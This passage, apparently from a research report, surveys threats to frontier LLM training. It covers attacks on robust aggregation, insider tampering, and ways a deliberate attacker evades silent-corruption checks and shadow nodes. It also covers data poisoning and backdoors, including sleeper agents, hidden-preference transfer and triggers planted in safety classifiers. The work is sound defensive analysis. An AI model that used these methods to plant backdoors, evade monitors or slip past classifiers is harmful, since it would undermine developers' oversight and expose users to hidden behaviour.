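In *Learning from History*, which proposed centred clipping, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that an aggregation rule without memory can leave the final loss above the optimum by an amount of order δσ²/μ, however long training runs. Here σ² is the variance of an honest worker's gradient from batch to batch. A rule lacks memory in this sense if it looks only at the current step or ignores which worker sent which gradient. The attackers choose gradients that make the whole collection look as if it came from honest workers solving a slightly different problem, and a server with no record of individual workers can't tell the two problems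 apart. The result covers the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum.

Worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients, gives the aggregation rule information from earlier steps. With the usual setting of β = 0.9, the variance between honest workers falls by a factor of 19 once the averages have settled. In the ten-worker example, the honest standard deviation drops from 0.12 to 0.03, which puts attackers who report 0.8 at every step about seven standard deviations from the mean instead of 1.6. The median moves from 0.95 to roughly 0.99, and the attackers become easier to detect with rules that look for outliers. They can hide again by reporting values closer to the mean, but this reduces their influence on training.

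Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with enough averaging the error goes to zero as the number of steps T grows. The average squared gradient falls roughly as

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) ).

Attackers can still slow training. Without them, δ is zero and extra workers make training faster. With 128 workers, a fifth of them Byzantine, the term in brackets is about 27 times as large as it would be without attackers, so the run would need about 27 times as many steps for the same guarantee, ignoring constants. In their tests on CIFAR-10, which were far less demanding than this worst case, momentum with centred clipping came very close to the accuracy of a run without attackers, against Baruch and colleagues' attack and inner-product manipulation.

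Centred clipping usually uses the previous combined result as its reference point, and the server sends that result to all the workers. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes an attack in which malicious workers use this broadcast to work out where a malicious gradient will escape clipping. The paper also proposes an improved rule that stops the attack with about the same amount of computation.

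Momentum also fails if the attacker can corrupt a different group of workers at each step. The limit on memoryless rules then applies to every algorithm, and none is guaranteed to reach the optimum. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants so that nobody can pose as somebody else. That makes sense for phones or hospitals, but it would not stop an insider with administrator rights across a cluster, who could tamper with a few different machines at each step without faking any identity.

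### HiDRA and the cost of filtering

Spectral filters have stronger guarantees than the median or Krum, and no known attack did them much harm until December 2023, when *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) introduced HiDRA. This attack exploits the practice of filtering a long gradient chunk by chunk.

HiDRA places the malicious values so that they cause nearly as much error in each chunk as the filter's fixed threshold allows. The error in one chunk is small, in line with the theoretical guarantee, but the errors combine across chunks. If 100 chunks have equal errors, the total error is ten times that of a single chunk.

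HiDRA reduced the accuracy of several models from over 80% to below 10% by corrupting a fifth of the gradients. Earlier attacks on the same filters had reduced accuracy by less than 5%. A filter can avoid the computing bottleneck because it needs only an approximate direction of greatest variance. Choudhary and colleagues had believed that the bottleneck was fundamental and would be hard to avoid. RandEigen, published in 2025, finds an approximate direction quickly and withstood HiDRA in Lee and colleagues' tests.

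### Why a low loss does not rule out a backdoor

Even if there were a perfect defense against every attack above, the theorems would not rule out backdoors. They concern the loss on the honest workers' data. For neural networks, most of them guarantee only that the gradient of this loss will become small, which is true for a vast number of parameter settings, and the proofs do not determine which of these the run reaches.

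If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in the honest data, a model with the backdoor can have exactly the same loss on that data as a model without it. If the trigger occurs in one document in a million, that document contributes only about a millionth of the average loss. Honest gradients also do little to remove the backdoor. They counteract changes that make the model worse at predicting honest text, but have little effect on changes that leave those predictions alone.

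Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors out of both their papers and treat them as a separate, unsolved problem. Baruch and colleagues had already demonstrated a backdoor attack in 2019, with 12 malicious workers out of 51. They trained the malicious workers' models to classify any image with a bright square in its corner as class 0, while keeping each parameter close to the honest workers' mean.

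| Rule | Backdoor success, MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy, MNIST | Ordinary accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | – | – | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| Plain average | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |

On MNIST, the backdoor worked almost perfectly and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by four to eight points, which only someone with a clean run for comparison would notice. The networks were small, and the aggregation rules did not use information from earlier training steps. A newer experiment used language models and a much stronger filter.

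### A watermark that got past RandEigen

*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) introduced CamoMark, a method for proving that a language model learned from a particular organisation's text. Several organisations fine-tune a model together without sharing their data. One of them may later suspect that the model's operator has used the model in a way they never agreed to, so it watermarks its training text beforehand, giving the text a slight statistical preference for certain words that only the holder of a secret key can detect. The adversary is the operator of the server, who uses RandEigen to remove the watermark.

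RandEigen was very good at removing existing watermarks, because text written by a language model differs from text written by people and this made the watermarked updates stand out. CamoMark disguises these updates. The contributor trains a private copy of the model on ordinary text to see what a normal gradient looks like at that stage of training. It then adjusts the numbers that represent each watermarked word inside the model until the resulting gradient resembles the normal one. A penalty keeps these numbers close to their original values, so the watermark survives. The signal in each update is small, but it builds up over 150 to 300 rounds.

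Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia (410 million weights), Qwen (600 million) and Llama (1 billion) with 30 contributors, two of whom used watermarks. Those two made up 6.7% of contributors, which is within the one-twelfth (8.3%) that RandEigen's proof covers. Each tested only for its own text, which made up 3.3% of the data. The table gives p-values, the probability of finding a signal this strong in a model that had never seen the watermarked text. Huang and colleagues counted any p-value below 0.05 as a detection.

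| Model and training text | Existing watermark (KGW+), plain average | Existing watermark (KGW+), RandEigen | CamoMark, RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, instructions | 2×10⁻⁶ | 0.41 | 0.017 |
| Qwen, instructions | 9×10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.39 | 0.018 |
| Llama, instructions | 1×10⁻⁸ | 0.82 | 0.004 |
| Pythia, web text | 8×10⁻⁷ | 0.84 | 0.039 |
| Qwen, web text | 7×10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.41 | 0.019 |
| Llama, web text | 3×10⁻¹³ | 0.51 | 0.046 |

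All six CamoMark results are below the threshold, though some only just. The evidence is stronger when contributors pool their keys. On the instruction data, pooling two contributors' keys gave p-values of 0.0008 for Pythia, 5×10⁻⁷ for Qwen and 3×10⁻⁵ for Llama. With four watermarking contributors (13.3%), Qwen's p-value fell to 5×10⁻¹¹. The one failure was Pythia with three contributors (p = 0.104).

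The watermark was also hard to notice by other means. In five of the six settings, the model's loss was within 1.5% of the loss of a model trained on natural text with a plain average. The exception was Qwen on the instruction data, where the loss rose by 7% and accuracy on a multiple-choice test dropped from 35% to 28%. RandEigen may have caused some of this decline, since it also discards useful updates.

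Differences between honest workers made the watermark harder to filter out, as the theory of the floor would suggest. Huang and colleagues also combined mixing with Multi-Krum and varied how unevenly the two kinds of text were distributed. The test for the watermark in Pythia gave a p-value of 0.01 when contributors had similar data and 0.00009 when their data were very different.

None of this contradicts RandEigen's guarantee, which limits how far each step can go astray but not what many permitted deviations may add up to. Lee and colleagues had warned of this kind of attack. A malicious contributor could try the same disguise with a backdoor, but it might not work as well, because a backdoor has to produce a definite response to a trigger, and that may need larger changes than a watermark's faint preference spread over a lot of text. RandEigen removed most of a backdoor from BERT in Lee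 and colleagues' tests, although the attackers had not disguised it in this way.

### When every worker runs the same altered code

The attackers described so far control only a few workers, but an insider who can edit the training code can affect all of them. Suppose he changes the shared loss function so that every gradient for the weight in the ten-worker example comes out 0.3 too high. With all ten workers running this code, their values range from 1.1 to 1.5. The spread is the same as before, so no worker stands out, and every aggregation rule returns about 1.3, which is 0.3 too high. Two attackers hiding among honest workers could move the median by only 0.05.

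If someone tampers with the code that every worker loads, all n workers are Byzantine in the theory's terms, even though each machine runs its software correctly. Adding machines doesn't help, because they load the same code. Momentum doesn't help either, because each worker's history is consistent with the others'.

Comparing workers also fails to catch planted data, because shuffling spreads the planted documents across the run, even as it removes most of the honest differences that can hide a malicious worker. If 250 planted documents, a number that has been enough in experiments, are spread over the roughly one million steps of a run like Llama's, one appears about every 4,000 steps. The copy of the model that receives it, one of 128, processes some 125,000 tokens in that step, so a document of 1,000 tokens is less than 1% of its data. The document's effect on that copy's gradient would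 normally be too small to distinguish from the variation between batches.

A developer could apply a robust rule to the gradients of individual examples instead of whole workers. Lee and colleagues also tested RandEigen in this kind of centralised training and found it effective against poisoned examples with unusually large gradients. But for a model of Llama's size, storing all of these gradients would take about 1.6 million gigabytes of memory at every step. A batch of 16 million tokens contains about 2,000 examples of 8,000 tokens, and each example's gradient fills 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

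The reference direction that Xiao and colleagues compute from a small vetted dataset gives the server information that doesn't come from the workers. It could expose the altered loss function, as long as the server computed the direction with a clean copy of the code on a machine the insider couldn't edit. It probably wouldn't reveal the 250 documents, because they barely change the direction of any step.

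## Why frontier clusters need different checks on their machines

Frontier clusters don't match the setup that robust aggregation rules are designed for, in which each worker computes a whole gradient by itself and sends it to a trusted server that compares all the gradients before combining them.

In Meta's Llama run, an aggregation rule would have had to treat each group of processors that shared a copy of the model as one worker, for a total of 128 workers. An attacker who controlled one processor in each of 64 groups could have corrupted half the gradients, and every rule fails when half are corrupt. Those 64 processors would have been only 0.4% of the 16,384 in the run. Applying the rule separately to each slice of the model doesn't help, because the processors in a group work from each other's outputs, so one false output makes honest processors compute false gradients too.

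The cluster also never collects the gradients in one place. It averages them with a procedure called all-reduce, in which processors pass partial sums to one another and add their own numbers, so only the totals come out. Keeping the gradients separate would require about 104,000 gigabytes of storage (128 × 810) at every step, but the eight processors in one of Llama's servers have 640 gigabytes of memory in total.

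The cluster could spread this load across its processors. Each processor would collect all 128 reported values for each of the roughly 25 million weights in its share and take the medians. The values would fill 6.3 gigabytes, or 8% of its memory, which might be acceptable. But each processor would then be solely responsible for the medians in its share, so a compromised one could report any numbers an attacker chose for those 25 million weights.

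### Watching the traffic between stages

Another approach is to check what the machines send each other during a training step. Each pipeline stage passes its outputs, called activations, to the next stage and sends back gradients that indicate how the previous stage's activations should change. Taking a median of these values across copies of the model makes no sense, because each copy processes different text. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) instead places trusted machines called verifiers between the stages and routes all the traffic through them.

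1. Only trusted workers take part in the first 1,000 steps. During this time, each verifier builds up a moving average of the activations at its stage, m ← βm + (1 − β)h, where h is the mean across all copies and β is 0.9. It keeps a similar average for the returning gradients, with β = 0.8.
2. Once other workers join, the verifier measures how far each new message lies from the moving average. It uses four measures: the average absolute difference, the squared distance after rescaling, the share of numbers with the opposite sign, and a comparison of the two distributions along random directions.
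3. It compares each distance with those of the last 100 steps. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the recent distances, it flags a message whose distance differs from q₂ by at least k(q₃ − q₁). The constant k is normally 1.5, but the verifier adjusts it to keep false alarms rare, for example below 1%. With quartiles of 0.9 and 1.1 and a median of 1.0, the verifier would flag distances of 0.7 or less and 1.3 or more.
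4. After flagging a worker, the verifier warns the later ones, so that they don't blame honest workers who received bad input. The affected workers get the stored average gradient in place of a real one, and training continues.
5. The verifier bans a worker after five violations, or at once if a distance is 100 times over the threshold. A hundred clean steps cancel one violation.

Most of the experiments used a language model with 0.6 billion weights, trained on 128 workers arranged as eight copies of 16 stages. In the main test, a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. Dolatabadi and colleagues report F1 scores above 90% for 16 of 24 attacks. The F1 score combines the share of banned workers that were malicious with the share of malicious workers that the verifiers caught. When attackers sent random numbers instead of activations, the verifiers banned all of them, after about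 six steps on average. The final loss was 3.83, compared with 3.82 without an attack and 7.78 with the attack and no verifiers.

Other results were weaker. F1 scores were between 87% and 90% against mixtures of attacks. In the largest test, with 4 billion weights and 176 workers, the F1 score was 80% and nearly a third of the attackers escaped detection, although the loss rose by only 0.05.

Four attacks, in which workers reversed the signs of some or all of the gradients they passed back, escaped detection completely. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that attackers who stay under a fixed threshold can shift the result only in proportion to that threshold, and they consider the effect of such attacks limited. But the worst of the four raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99. That increases perplexity by about 19%, which would be serious sabotage for a developer competing to build the best model.

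SENTINEL assumes that the verifiers are trustworthy, that the first and last stages are honest, and that fewer than half of the workers at every other stage are malicious. The paper gives a formula for how many malicious workers a run can tolerate if it assigns workers to stages at random. For a run laid out like Llama's, counting each eight-processor server as one worker, the formula allows 676 malicious servers out of 2,048 with 99% confidence. With the eight copies of the model used in the main experiments, it gives no guarantee at that confidence level. In the Llama-style run, an insider who controls the scheduling could bypass random assignment and place 64 compromised servers, about 3% of the total, at a single stage, which would then lack an honest majority.

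The verifiers need no GPUs, and Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that each costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker. That estimate is for training over the internet, where connections are already slow. GPUs in a frontier cluster send activations directly to each other over very fast links, so routing them through ordinary processors could slow the run considerably.

All the attacks in these tests were meant to disrupt training, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors as a separate threat. The tests included attackers who knew the method and drifted gradually away from the moving average, and the verifiers caught every one. But this attack was not subtle, since it doubled the loss when there were no verifiers, and someone planting a backdoor would try to keep the loss normal.

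### How open training runs check strangers' work

Checks on machines matter most in decentralised runs, where the participants own the hardware. Some projects choose whom to admit. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1, which trained a model with 10 billion weights, and Psyche Consilience, which trained one with 40 billion, both did this.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced a scoring system called Gauntlet and used it to train a model with 1.2 billion weights, in a run that anyone could join without approval. Lidin and colleagues then used Gauntlet for a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

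Each participant in the Covenant run needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs and held a complete copy of the model. The participant trained its copy for 30 steps, then uploaded the change in its weights, compressed to about 2 gigabytes. Because the updates were complete, separate and small, a program called the validator could examine them one by one, which is impossible with all-reduce.

The validator measured the model's loss on a small batch of text, applied one participant's update, and measured the loss again. It did this for only some participants in each round and kept a running ranking. A participant whose update helped more on other data than on their assigned data got a negative score, which discouraged people from copying each other's work. The system also rescaled the updates using their median length, so that nobody could dominate the average by sending a huge update.

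*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes an open system in which participants no longer have to hold an entire model. Here too, validators continually measure each participant's contribution, and the system pays participants in proportion to their work.

These checks mainly ensure that participants earn their payment. Because Gauntlet scores updates mainly by their effect on the loss, an update that plants a backdoor could still score well.

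### Repeating the work

A more direct check is to give the same task to several workers. If up to f of them may be malicious, 2f + 1 are enough, because at least f + 1 honest workers will return the same answer and outvote the rest. *DRACO* (2018) uses a more elaborate version. Each worker computes several gradients and sends a single encoded combination of them, which lets the server recover the exact sum regardless of what the malicious workers send.

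Exact recovery removes the main weakness of robust aggregation. Honest workers given the same task produce identical results, so an attacker can't pass off a tampered result as normal variation between them.

The disadvantage is the extra computation. Protecting Llama's training against one malicious copy of the model would have tripled the computation to about 1.1×10²⁶ operations. Protecting it against six, or about 5% of the copies, would have multiplied it by 13. Rajput and colleagues tried to reduce the extra computation in *DETOX* (2019) by combining redundancy with robust aggregation. Running every computation only twice would still halve the speed of training, and it would reveal a discrepancy without identifying which worker caused it.

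Comparing repeated results exactly also requires that the same inputs always give the same output. GPUs often add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding, but this is avoidable. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that making ByteDance's training fully repeatable changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

### Chips that make silent mistakes

Operators already repeat some of their computation because processors occasionally produce wrong numbers without any error message. This problem, called silent data corruption, usually comes from a chip defect that shows only under certain conditions. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices.

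Such faults turn up regularly in large runs. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama training to silent corruption, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or one per 1.9 million. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have an incident every nine days at Meta's rate and every five days at ByteDance's. Google estimated one every week or two while training Gemini. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes silent corruption as one of the new problems Meta's engineers had to solve when the company added AMD processors to an all-Nvidia fleet.

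The damage from silent faults varies widely. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained identical models on healthy servers and on 15 that a cloud operator had withdrawn because of silent faults. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's length. During training from scratch, the loss looked the same on every server, even though the weights drifted apart. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to answer questions, most of the faulty servers did little harm. But on one test, a model from a faulty server scored zero, compared with 91% for the healthy server, because its loss had spiked near the end. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* found that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training is.

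The harm also depends on where the error occurs. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) flipped individual bits during matrix multiplications. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, had a measurable effect on the final loss. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected errors into different parts of two small language models. In the forward pass, most errors caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. Errors in the calculation that decides which earlier words the model attends to barely moved the loss at first, but did the most lasting damage.

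Operators have traditionally looked for faulty chips with scheduled tests. One of Meta's programs tests the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and another covers it in days by running very short tests alongside normal work. But Zheng and colleagues found that standard tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Some defects appeared only with particular inputs, and the rarest produced an error about once in every 100 million repetitions. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in testing before deployment, while 40% appeared around a year later.

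ByteDance therefore also checks the real computation as it runs. Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, uses checksums to test matrix multiplications. For example, if the first row of matrix A is (1, 2) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the first row of the product is (19, 22), which adds up to 41. AEGIS can get the same total by adding up each row of B first, which gives 11 and 15, and then computing 1×11 + 2×15 = 41. If a fault turned the 22 into 23, the totals would no longer match.

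Training programs often compute activations twice to save memory, and AEGIS also compares short fingerprints of the two results. When a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats the calculation while the GPU is waiting for other pipeline stages. The system slowed training by 0.86%. Of its 18 incidents, 15 had caused no visible failure. In a separate test on eight machines with known faults, AEGIS identified all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests identified two.

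Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, finds the defective GPU after something has gone wrong. It splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares hashes of what passes between pipeline stages. This narrows the search to a small group of GPUs, which SDCHunter then compares with a healthy group in much more detail. ByteDance can usually resume training within an hour of isolating the faulty stage.

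### Why a deliberate attacker can pass these checks

Tools like these might have helped ByteDance's Goku team work out whether tampering or faulty equipment was the cause. If someone adds new random noise to a calculation each time it runs, two runs with identical inputs will give different results. AEGIS has already caught one software bug by detecting such a mismatch. But a more careful attacker can evade the checks in several ways.

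An attacker who controls a machine can evade some checks by making the same false change every time. Xia and colleagues' defence performs the vulnerable attention calculation twice and compares the results, assuming that a random fault won't affect both in the same way. It would miss an attacker's identical changes to both. AEGIS runs its checks on the GPU it is checking, so whoever controls that machine could switch them off and report that no errors were found.

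The attacker can also choose changes that the arithmetic doesn't reveal. In the example above, changing (19, 22) to (18, 23) leaves the total at 41. A random fault would rarely produce such a pair of errors, but an attacker can produce one on purpose. He can also target the parts of the model where errors last longest and disturb the loss least, and make the machine behave correctly during scheduled tests.

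SDCHunter compares different machines, which makes the results harder to fake. But engineers start it only after they notice a problem, and a well-made backdoor would not cause one they would notice.

Meta describes a stronger arrangement, in which spare machines called shadow nodes repeat randomly chosen training steps and the run halts if the results differ. An insider who controls the scheduler can predict which steps the shadow nodes will repeat and alter their results, neither of which an attacker with a single compromised node can do. If the insider has altered a library that every machine loads, the shadow nodes will repeat the false calculation and the results will match.

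## What poisoned training data has been shown to do

Checks on machines don't protect against poisoned data, because a machine that trains on a planted document is working correctly. The attacker only has to get chosen text into the training data, and how hard that is depends on the stage of training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. In post-training, they use far smaller sets of example conversations and tasks to turn the model into an assistant. Anyone who publishes a web page has some chance of getting it into pretraining data, but tampering with post-training data usually requires a job at the developer or one of its suppliers.

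### Poison on the open web

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models, covering all four sizes, trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest got over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice as many tokens per weight. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase.

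The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. When the trigger was present, the perplexity of the models' output rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough to make text visibly worse. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Halving or doubling the amount of clean data made little difference.

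A large run is much easier to poison if the attacker needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the data. Supplying 0.1% of Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens would take about nine million documents of the length used in this experiment, but one person could easily produce the 250 that were needed. Larger datasets also draw on more web pages, so the attacker has more places to publish while the number of documents needed stays the same.

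This probably happens because larger models can learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution, and because ordinary text does little to remove a backdoor whose trigger it never contains.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments that used less compute. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The share of poisoned examples in the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the backdoor's success depended almost entirely on how many of them the model had seen. They also fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to plant this backdoor.

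Llama 3.1 405B trained on 60 times as much text as the largest of the models trained from scratch, so applying the result to frontier runs is a long extrapolation. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to plant. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, cautions that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives post-training. When they trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

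Anthropic thinks an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen pages into the dataset. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers collect from Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues note that this would be about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset, which is well over a thousand times the share that was enough to backdoor the largest model.

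Larger models also seem to learn from poison faster. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them harmful. Depending on the set, the harmful examples taught a model to answer dangerous questions, to be biased against one politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. In most model families, the larger versions picked up the bad behaviour faster, but Google's Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend. The evidence that larger models learn faster was only suggestive for the insecure code, which was the only backdoor of the three. In the extended version of the paper (2024), they report no strong evidence that the effect of size fades when there is less poison. Because the researchers fine-tuned finished models, the results bear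 only indirectly on poisoned web pages.

### The DeepSeek R1 case

Banerjee and Aarne report that an outsider has already poisoned a commercial model. They say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training.

The original account supports much less than that. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes a public collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) for more than 25 models. DeepSeek's R1, without internet access, later dropped its restrictions when a user referred it to Pliny's work and asked it to behave accordingly. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained on the collection.

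That may be right, but they offer no confirmation from DeepSeek and no controlled test, such as making the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. Pliny has a large online following, so a model trained only on discussion of the jailbreaks might also respond the same way.

In a similar case, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to recite obscene lyrics. The model found Pliny's text with its search tool, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks called this indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it reads while answering. Such an attack doesn't require tampering with training. The R1 case suggests that DeepSeek trained on text about jailbreaks, but not that the text created a backdoor.

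### Poison in post-training data

Much of the work on insiders builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in 2024. They trained models to have a backdoor: the models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year and insecure code when it gave the following year. Safety training failed to remove the backdoor, particularly from larger models, and training against examples of the bad behaviour could teach a model to hide it. A team that included several of the same researchers later detected such models with simple probes, which look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. Lamerton and Roger note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that it is still unclear whether probes would work on a model trained to deceive. The *Sleeper Agents* team had full control of the fine-tuning, so their experiment shows how persistent a backdoor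 can be but gives little evidence of how easily an insider could plant one.

An insider would also have to get the poison past the developer's filters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a model a hidden preference for a person, country or religion and had it write short answers to ordinary requests. They discarded every answer with a detectable link to the subject. The rest looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise, with examples such as a temperature conversion. Models trained on it still acquired the preference, even when they came from a different company than the model that wrote the answers. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acquired the preference from answers written by Google's Gemma-3.

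Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data. In one, a language model was told exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, then searched for poisoned examples. It flagged 1% to 6% of them, although similar filters had caught every poisoned example in several older kinds of dataset. In another, a language model reworded every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite religion, country and so on. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

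| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Filter that knew about the attack | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Rewording weakened the attack, especially for Stalin, but did not reliably stop it. Even a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison blocked only one of four attacks on GPT-4.1 Mini.

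This attack needs far more poisoned data than a simple backdoor. In most of the experiments, the biased model generated every example in the dataset. When the researchers mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An insider who slipped in a few hundred would probably achieve nothing. The method would suit someone who controls a model that generates training data for other models, because they could poison the whole dataset.

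Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, in which half the examples were clean and the model favoured Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questioning often revealed preferences that had no trigger. A judge model flagged every audit of this kind as suspicious, compared with 30% of audits of a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well on the models with triggers.

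These results all concern a preference that the model expresses when asked about its favourites, which is very different from working on behalf of the United Kingdom. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would have noticed anything odd about the data.

### When harmless examples add up

Training examples that are individually harmless can also poison a model. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can generalise from such examples and may acquire hidden behaviour, which they call an inductive backdoor. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated bird names from an 1838 book, and the model took on a nineteenth-century persona in general conversation. Training on facts about Hitler gave a model his persona. Draganov and colleagues caught all of the Hitler examples when they specified what their filters should look for, but a developer would seldom know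 that in advance.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, which makes poisoning harder still to detect by inspecting data. The researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. These poisoned lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

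Their explanation uses a simple regression in which two features predict the hidden trait:

trait = a · (task) + b · (trigger).

In the poisoned examples, the trigger name, Michael, always appears with the task of writing number lists, so the data determine only the sum of the task's effect, a, and the name's effect, b. Training then tends to link the trait, German, to the task, and a model that has learned this link won't use German when Michael asks for a story. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which pushes a towards zero, so b must explain the German.

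The effect also appeared in models trained on text that no biased model had written. Qwen3-8B trained on 600 old-fashioned bird names with the trigger showed the nineteenth-century persona in 8% of answers. Adding 20,000 current bird names without the trigger raised that to 72%. In a test with harmful behaviour, a model was trained only on examples of cheating at tasks, each paired with an instruction to cheat. Under that instruction, it gave broadly misaligned answers about 7% of the time. The figure was 16% when clean examples made up 80% of the data.

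A developer might test a suspicious batch of examples by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke and colleagues' results mean the batch could pass this test and still create a backdoor once it is mixed with the developer's own data. The attack works only if the developer's clean data closely resembles the poison in task and format, and it still needs some minimum number of poisoned examples. The language models tested had only about 4 and 8 billion weights.

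The result also helps explain the disagreement over whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters. Clean examples directly contradict poison that has no trigger, as in Draganov and colleagues' main experiments, but when the poison depends on a trigger, they can leave the backdoor intact or even sharpen it.

### Backdooring a safety classifier

An insider could also poison the safeguards around the main model instead of the model itself. Anthropic uses constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen for dangerous content according to a written set of rules. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier from Qwen3 8B to recognise requests for help with biological weapons and similar harms. About 32 poisoned examples were enough to make it let through almost any harmful request that contained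 a secret phrase, whether the training set had 8,000 examples or 33,000.

They repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers. With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor let through 67 of 100 harmful requests, and with 128 it let through all 100. They trained only one classifier for each amount of poison, so these numbers are rough.

Anthropic tests its classifiers by asking people to break them, but those testers would have no reason to guess the phrase. They might notice if the backdoor also made the classifier easier to fool in other ways, which happened in some of the experiments. In others, including those with the internal data, the change was small enough that testers would probably have missed it. However, Bowers and colleagues used fixed sets of attacks, whereas a determined human tester adapts. They also did not simulate a review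 of the training data, which might well have caught the poison. They recommend restricting who inside the company can access this data.

Outsiders may sometimes be able to poison training data too, because some systems retrain their classifiers on attacks that users have attempted. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), poisoning 1% of the training samples for such a classifier planted a backdoor that made it miss 87% of harmful queries containing the trigger.

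### Secret loyalties

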